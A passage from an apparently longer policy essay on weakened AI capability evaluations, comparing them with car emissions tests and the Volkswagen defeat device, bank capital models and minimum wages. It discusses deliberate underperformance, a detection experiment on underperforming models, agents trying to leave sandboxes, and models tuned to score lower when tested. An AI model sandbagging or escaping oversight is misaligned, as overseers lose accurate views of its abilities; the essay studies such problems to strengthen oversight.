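To judge intent, she needs evidence about when and why the developer made the change. A security plan dated before the first test, or a record of an agent trying to leave the sandbox, would support the developer's security explanation. Switching search off two days after a trial run scored 58% would look much worse. She should also check whether the developer applied the same restriction elsewhere. The security explanation would be hard to believe if the same agent kept its web access on the same servers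 for the programming benchmarks in the company's advertising.

She would also ask whether the developer considered a less damaging alternative, such as the sealed copy, and whether it disclosed the restriction and added a safety margin. Most developers hiding a dangerous ability would have little reason to draw attention to the missing tool. None of this alone proves intent, because an honest team may keep poor records or overlook an obvious alternative.

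The choice of tasks needs similar scrutiny. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that a model does badly, and suggest having outsiders validate the selection. In its tests of AI research, Google DeepMind left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they required internet access. The reason is plausible, and a reviewer can estimate how much the omission could matter. If a model averaged 0.60 on the other five tasks and matched the human solutions, which score 1, on the missing two, its average would rise to 0.71. The omission would be harmless if the alert threshold were well above 0.71.

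### The cost of false alarms

Offsetting changes may be rare, and if they are, even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag evaluations by honest developers. If 50 of 1,000 evaluations contain an offsetting change, and a check flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it will flag 40 manipulated evaluations and 95 others, so about 70% of the flags will be false. Running a second, independent check with the same accuracy on those 135 evaluations would leave about 42 flagged, of which 32 are manipulated.

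The same harmless quirk can cause errors in several checks at once. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the odd habits of benign models interfered with both the transcript analysis and the probes. The rules may also have encouraged the blue team to overstate its suspicions, because it could win only by assigning a probability of at least 90% to every underperforming model. Regulators could create the same problem by rewarding reviewers for the number of violations they find.

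A false alarm can delay a launch, take engineers away from other safety work and lead to safeguards that the model does not need. It can also discourage sensible precautions, such as cutting an agent off from the internet, if developers fear that these will look like cheating. Reviewers can reduce these harms by first doing a small re-run with the suspect setting restored, which may require little more than computation. They can reserve interviews and searches of internal records for cases where the re-run changes the decision about safeguards.

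Reviewers also need to avoid punishing developers for openness. Anthropic disclosed that it had turned thinking off, so reviewers can question that choice, but they can't do the same for a company that publishes no settings. If only disclosed weaknesses attract suspicion, developers will learn to disclose less. Reviewers should therefore treat an undisclosed setting as no better than the weakest plausible one until the developer provides the record.

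## Minimum standards in vehicle testing, banking and wages

The European Commission's enforcement powers over AI models began only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how developers respond to rules on testing. Car makers, banks and employers have been subject to minimum standards for much longer. In each case, a rule fixed one variable but not related ones, and researchers or regulators later tried to measure how much the others had changed.

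### The European laboratory test for cars

In 2009 the European Union set mandatory limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. Each model's official figure came from a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Nearly all the carbon in fuel turns into CO2, so the same test gave the official fuel consumption.

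The test fixed the speeds but left other conditions partly open. A car on rollers does not push through air or roll along a road, so the laboratory has to add this resistance artificially. Laboratories used figures supplied by the manufacturer, and independent organisations that measured the resistance themselves got higher values. Air conditioning stayed off during the test, and the procedure allowed small departures from the prescribed conditions. *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* (Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, lists several ways to lower the official figure without saving fuel on the road. They include a lighter test car, tyres with low rolling resistance and less use of the alternator, which charges the battery.

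Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with the fuel drivers actually used. Most of them work at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The gap between road and official emissions, as a percentage of the official value, grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. A car that officially used 5 litres per 100 km would have used about 5.4 litres on the road if it was from 2001 and almost 7 if it was from 2017.

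Their estimate for the whole European Union, based on a German website where drivers record their fuel use, shows how much of the official progress was missing on the road:

| Average for new cars | 2001 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official CO2 emissions | 170 g/km | 119 g/km | −51 g/km (30%) |
| Estimated emissions on the road | 182 g/km | 163 g/km | −19 g/km (10%) |

Individual drivers differ a great deal, but these differences largely average out over thousands of cars. Tietge and colleagues combined 15 sources from eight countries, covering about 1.3 million cars. The sources included drivers' own records, fuel cards, company fleets and magazine tests. People who log their fuel use may not be typical motorists, but a German household survey designed to represent the population gave similar results. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests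 that the test is the cause, because a gradual change in driving habits would not explain such jumps.

It is harder to establish how much of the gap manufacturers created by exploiting the test. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than half of it to tolerances and other flexibilities in the laboratory, and another that attributes more than a third to the resistance figures. Ligterink and colleagues divide the gap among four causes of similar size: road conditions and driving unlike those in the test, equipment that the test ignored, optimised testing within the permitted range, and technology that works especially well in the test. They conclude that only the last two had increased since 2007. The two teams overlap, since Ligterink and Tietge worked on both papers.

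The answers differ partly because some explain the size of the gap and others its growth. In the Dutch fuel-card data that Ligterink and colleagues used, the gap rose from about 12% in 2008 to 40% in 2014. If each of the four causes contributed about 10 points in 2014, the two that had grown could explain at most 20 of the 28 additional points. Zemo's *TNO report says that CO2 reductions are overstated due to test-cycle 'flexibilities'* describes an earlier estimate by the Dutch research organisation TNO that manufacturers' use of the test procedures accounted for about a third of the official reductions, or 9 g/km. All these estimates are consistent with real improvements in the cars.

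The gap stopped growing after 2015, and Tietge and colleagues are unsure why. Manufacturers had already met their 2015 target, so they were under less pressure to reduce the official figures. They may also have used up most of the available flexibility, or become more cautious under public scrutiny. Sales of diesel cars, which tend to have a larger gap, had fallen as well.

### Defeat devices and Volkswagen

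Manufacturers may lawfully choose the most favourable test conditions within a tolerance, but they may not fit a defeat device. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines a defeat device as one that bypasses, defeats or disables a required part of a vehicle's emission controls. A federal rule for heavy-duty vehicles (eCFR, *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*) applies the term, with some exceptions, to a control device that makes the emission system less effective under conditions reasonably expected in normal use.

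The official test alone cannot show whether a vehicle has such a device, because the device may work perfectly during that test. A related rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) therefore lets the EPA use other driving cycles. If the agency investigates a design, the manufacturer must show that its emission controls do not become less effective in normal use, unless an exception applies.

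Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the pollution controls on fully only then. On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice alleging that Volkswagen had installed such software in its 2.0-litre diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years. On the road, these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health. A second notice in November concerned 3.0-litre models that emitted up to nine times the limit. Later that month, Volkswagen officials told the agency that the software had been in all US 3.0-litre diesel models since 2009.

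The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to resolve civil claims. The total is about $7,300 per vehicle, not counting the company's earlier settlements. The prospect of such penalties did not deter Volkswagen, perhaps because it did not expect anyone to find the software. The device had been on the road for about six years, although the official test was public and anyone could buy and examine the cars.

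The European fuel gap concerned CO2 and had several causes, many of them lawful, so the Volkswagen case, which involved illegal software and nitrogen oxides, does not explain it.

| Practice | What it changes | Legal position | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at the favourable end of a tolerance | The conditions of the test | Lawful within the permitted range | Correct the result to standard conditions |
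| Adding a system that stops the engine when the car is stationary | The car, with a larger saving in the test than on the road | Lawful | Use a more realistic driving cycle |
| Turning full emission controls on only during a test | The car's behaviour when it detects a test | Prohibited as a defeat device | Use unfamiliar tests, inspect the software and impose penalties |

### A new cycle and checks on the road

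From September 2017 the European Union began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has higher speeds, heavier test cars and stricter rules on tyres. According to the ICCT, the change reduced the gap for cars registered in Germany in 2018 from 33% to 8%. The gap then began to grow again.

Besides changing the driving cycle, the regulators addressed tolerances in the test. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) states that any practical test needs some tolerance but that manufacturers should not exploit it. It introduces a method for correcting the official CO2 figure to what the car would have emitted under the exact prescribed conditions, so a manufacturer gains less from testing at the edge of the permitted range. A later amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds rules on airflow simulations and on how cars coast on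 the rollers, to reduce the remaining flexibility.

Inspectors now also test cars on the road for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers must declare auxiliary emission strategies, which change how a car's emission controls work under particular conditions, and national authorities assess them by a common method. The Commission publishes a yearly list of strategies that the authorities have rejected. Some changes to emission controls have a legitimate purpose, so the regulation requires disclosure and review instead of banning them all.

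Authorities also took over some of the checks on cars already in use. When manufacturers ran these checks, they reported very few failures, even though they were recalling cars for emission problems. The authorities must now test a share of approved vehicle types every year and publish the results. They can use roadside sensors to find models with suspiciously high emissions and concentrate on those.

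Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have also carried standardised meters that record their fuel consumption. The European Commission received data on 916,216 cars for its first report and kept 617,194 after removing unusable records. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that petrol cars emitted 23.7% more CO2 than their official values and diesel cars 18.1% more, about half the gap under the old test.

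*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) analysed meter data for about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023. The gap between real-world and official CO2 emissions rose from 18% to 19% for petrol and diesel cars, including non-plug-in hybrids, and from 265% to 401% for plug-in hybrids. The average plug-in hybrid registered in 2023 therefore emitted about five times its official value.

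The official values for plug-in hybrids were wrong mainly because the procedure overestimated the share of distance people drive on electricity. A laboratory could therefore follow every instruction and still produce a misleading number. According to New Energy World, the Commission changed the calculation in 2025 and plans another adjustment for 2027, but an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze later corrections.

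Official average emissions, including electric cars, fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by 15%. Excluding electric cars, road emissions fell by 1%. Díaz and colleagues recommend a mechanism that would lower a manufacturer's future CO2 targets if the gap between its official and road emissions grows. The manufacturer would then have to make up for the excess emissions, and would gain less from a better laboratory figure unless its road emissions also fell.

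### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, requires them to keep a minimum ratio:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Risk weights determine how much each asset counts in the denominator. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 50% adds $50, and a safer loan adds less. The standard fixed the ratio, but banks with permission to use their own models could calculate many of the weights themselves. As The Edge Singapore explains, they estimated how likely a borrower was to default, how much the borrower would owe at that point and how much of it the bank would lose. Lower estimates shrink the denominator, so a bank can meet the same ratio with less capital.

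The Basel Committee found that different banks had calculated very different risk-weighted amounts for the same assets. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, calls some of this variation unwarranted and acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise the weights. But it says that internal models should allow more accurate measurement than a standard formula. A bank that knows its borrowers well may have good reason to use a lower weight.

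When two banks assign different risks to the same loan, at least one is wrong, but the difference does not show which one or whether the error was deliberate. Even honest modellers have little evidence about loans that rarely default. Suppose a bank has 1,000 independent loans of one type and none defaults in a year. This would happen about 5% of the time if the true default rate were 0.3%, and about 61% of the time if it were 0.05%. The bank could therefore choose either rate without clearly contradicting its data, although one is six times the other.

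The committee's final reforms restrict the estimates banks may put into their models and forbid models for some assets. Two broader measures limit the damage if the risk weights from the remaining models are too low. The leverage ratio compares capital with total exposure and ignores risk weights. The output floor requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. A&O Shearman's *Basel III Finally Finalized* describes the floor as a backstop that limits how far a bank can lower its requirements with its own models.

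A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of total exposure and $60 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard formula. The minimum capital ratio is 8% and the minimum leverage ratio is 3%. Under the standard formula alone, it would need $4.8 billion of capital.

| Risk-weighted assets from the bank's model | Capital needed under the risk-based ratio alone | With the leverage ratio added | With the output floor as well |
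|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $4.00 billion | $4.00 billion | $4.00 billion |
| $40 billion | $3.20 billion | $3.20 billion | $3.48 billion |
| $30 billion | $2.40 billion | $3.00 billion | $3.48 billion |

With the output floor, the bank gains nothing by pushing its model's result below $43.5 billion. The model can still reduce its capital requirement by up to 27.5% compared with the standard formula, which gives the bank a reason to build an accurate model but also some room to choose one that understates risk. The leverage ratio is harder to influence through modelling, but it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a risky loan of the same size. A bank constrained only by that ratio could move into riskier assets without raising more capital, so the two measures work better together.

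*Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* reports the Basel Committee's estimate of a 2.1% average increase for 84 large international banks, based on their position at the end of 2024. This small increase is weak evidence that most banks had not pushed their risk weights far below a defensible level, because it combines the effects of all the final reforms and because a bank can stay well below the standard formula without reaching the floor. The variation between banks is similarly weak evidence of abuse. Neither the average nor the variation isolates the capital that banks avoided by choosing convenient estimates.

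Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* calls the floor perhaps the most contentious part of the reforms and says that disagreement over its level delayed them by a year. The Basel Committee's oversight body agreed on 72.5% in December 2017. By October 2025, the floor was in effect in around 80% of the committee's 27 member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025).

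### Minimum wages

A minimum wage sets the least an employer may pay for an hour's work. It usually leaves the employer some freedom over health insurance, training, schedules and the number of hours offered. An employer whose wage bill rises could recover part of the cost by cutting back on one of these.

Clemens, Kahn and Meer (2018), in *The Minimum Wage, Fringe Benefits, and Worker Welfare*, looked for such a change in US survey data from 2011 to 2016. They found that when states changed their minimum wages, people became less likely to report having health insurance through an employer. The effect was largest in very low-paying occupations, where the loss of coverage offset 9% of the wage gains. In somewhat better-paid occupations, where wages also rose, the loss offset a larger share of the gains.

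In *Do Minimum Wages Affect Non-wage Job Attributes?*, Simon and Kaestner (2003) had earlier found that minimum wages had no discernible effect on the fringe benefits of low-skilled workers. They compared groups that minimum wages were likely to affect with groups they were unlikely to affect. The result was the same whether they used only differences between states or also included changes in the federal minimum.

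These findings may be less contradictory than they appear, because a 9% offset would be hard to detect. Suppose a higher minimum wage gives the average worker in a group an extra $1,000 a year, and health insurance is worth $6,000 a year to those who have it. A 9% offset is then $90 per worker, equivalent to a fall in coverage of only 1.5 percentage points. A survey that estimated the change to within 3 points could easily miss it. The two studies also cover different periods, and the cost of insurance or employers' willingness to drop it may have changed in between.

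Under either result, employers did not take back most of the wage increase through these benefits. The 9% covers only health insurance, so the total offset could be larger if employers also cut hours or made the work harder, or smaller if they improved something else to keep their staff. A government could set a separate minimum for benefits to prevent the loss of insurance, but a 9% offset is a weak reason to add another rule, especially one that small employers may find hard to follow.

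### What carries over to AI evaluations

The size of an offset depends heavily on how easily the regulated party can make it. Employers in very low-paying occupations took back about a tenth of the wage gains by cutting health insurance. In the car test, almost two thirds of the official fall in emissions between 2001 and 2017 did not occur on the road, although manufacturers' choices in the laboratory caused only part of that gap. Laboratory engineers could improve the official figure without upsetting customers, whereas workers notice when they lose their insurance and may leave. Most AI evaluation settings resemble those in the car test, since customers never see the scaffold or token budget that the testers used.

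A minimum can improve testing even if developers partly offset it. If a larger token budget adds 10 points to a model's score and a weaker scaffold removes 1, the evaluation is 9 points closer to what the model can do. But unlike with wages, where a worker benefits from every extra dollar, losing one point can change a safety decision if the score is close to the capability threshold.

Reviewers can partly correct for differences in the number of attempts, much as the EU corrects for test tolerances in vehicle testing. If a developer ran each task 12 times and kept the results, a reviewer can calculate what the score would have been with 10 attempts. This makes it easier to compare companies that used different numbers of attempts. Estimating the score for 50 attempts from 12 is less reliable, because a task that the model never solved in 12 runs may have a small chance of success or none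 at all. There is also no formula for the effect of a missing scaffold. Car engineers can correct for small deviations because they understand the physics, but in AI the reviewer would usually have to run the test again.

By analogy with the output floor, an outside team could run a standard configuration alongside the developer's own. But copying the 72.5% figure from banking would be a mistake. Suppose the developer reports 30%, the outside team gets 50% and the capability threshold is 40%. A floor at 72.5% of the outside team's score would raise the developer's score to about 36%, still below the threshold, even though the outside team had shown that the model could exceed it. Banks are allowed to report somewhat less risk than the standard formula gives because the formula may overstate it. A valid success in an AI test does not overstate ability in this way, so the regulator should use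 the higher score.

A rule against defeat devices could also be useful for AI. Volkswagen's device made its cars perform better during the test, whereas a developer who wanted to avoid safeguards would make its model perform worse. The rule could prohibit software or training that lowers dangerous capabilities specifically under test conditions, and require developers to declare every known difference between the tested and deployed models. As with emission controls, some differences would be legitimate, such as blocking certain requests from ordinary users.

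Such a rule would not cover most offsetting changes, because they alter the test rather than the model. In that respect they are more like using a tolerance than installing a defeat device. Regulators would still need to set minimum test conditions for settings such as tools and token budgets. The car rules also treat the two problems separately, correcting for tolerances and requiring disclosure of emission strategies.

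European authorities began running their own tests on cars in use after manufacturers' checks had found very few failures. An AI regulator could likewise test some released models each year without waiting for evidence of misconduct, and others because of warning signs, such as a large difference between a model's advertised programming ability and its reported hacking ability. The EU's access rules for AI models already give the Commission much of the authority needed to do this.

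### What does not carry over

Regulators last amended the old European driving cycle in the 1990s and used it until the WLTP replaced it. Keeping the test unchanged made it easier to exploit, but it also let researchers track the growing gap between test and road results for 17 years. AI evaluations are less stable. Developers replace tasks when models solve nearly all of them or when the answers leak, and they change scaffolds and token budgets at the same time. A lower score from one generation to the next may therefore reflect a harder test, a weaker setup or a less capable model. Keeping a few old tasks and settings alongside the new ones would allow some comparison, although the old tasks would gradually become less useful for measuring the latest models.

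A test's long record of accuracy can also give false confidence. Ligterink and colleagues concluded that the small gap between test results and real driving in earlier years was accidental and did not prove that the test was representative. The gap widened when manufacturers adopted technology that suited the test. An AI evaluation might similarly predict the real abilities of one generation of models and then fail for the next, perhaps because newer models depend more on keeping their private reasoning between steps. Past accuracy justifies trusting a test only while the models and the ways people use them remain similar.

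Cars change less after approval than AI models do. Repairs and software updates can alter a car's emissions, and the EPA approved modifications for many of the Volkswagen diesels already on the road, but new software will not let an old car do an entirely different job. An AI model can gain abilities within days if someone gives it a better scaffold or new tools, so checks on released models need to start soon after release and continue as tools improve.

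Fuel tests and dangerous-capability evaluations also measure different things. Researchers can estimate a car's typical fuel use by averaging over many drivers, and unusual drivers matter less as the sample grows. A dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to find the most that a plausible user or attacker could get from a model. If 999 people fail to get dangerous help and one skilled person succeeds, the average success rate is only 0.1%, but the model has the dangerous ability. A million ordinary conversations could therefore be less informative than a week's work by a small expert team. This also limits what AI regulators could learn from a counterpart to the fuel meter, though records of actual misuse would still help.

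Bank supervisors face a closer version of this problem, because a year without defaults does not prove that a loan is safe. But they can require more capital, which protects a bank against losses that its model failed to predict. An AI developer has no protection quite as general. A safety margin may lead it to add safeguards earlier, but they have to suit the danger, since a filter for questions about biology will not stop a cyberattack.

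Researchers studying wages can compare states that raised the minimum with states that did not. A powerful AI model often goes through one round of testing before its developer sells it in many countries, so there is no similar group of models tested without the rule. Only a few developers make such models, and they constantly change their models and methods. If scores fell after a regulator introduced a minimum elicitation level, it would be hard to tell from the scores alone whether the rule was the cause. The regulator could get a better answer by introducing the minimum in stages and requiring developers to run a sample of tasks under both their old and new settings.
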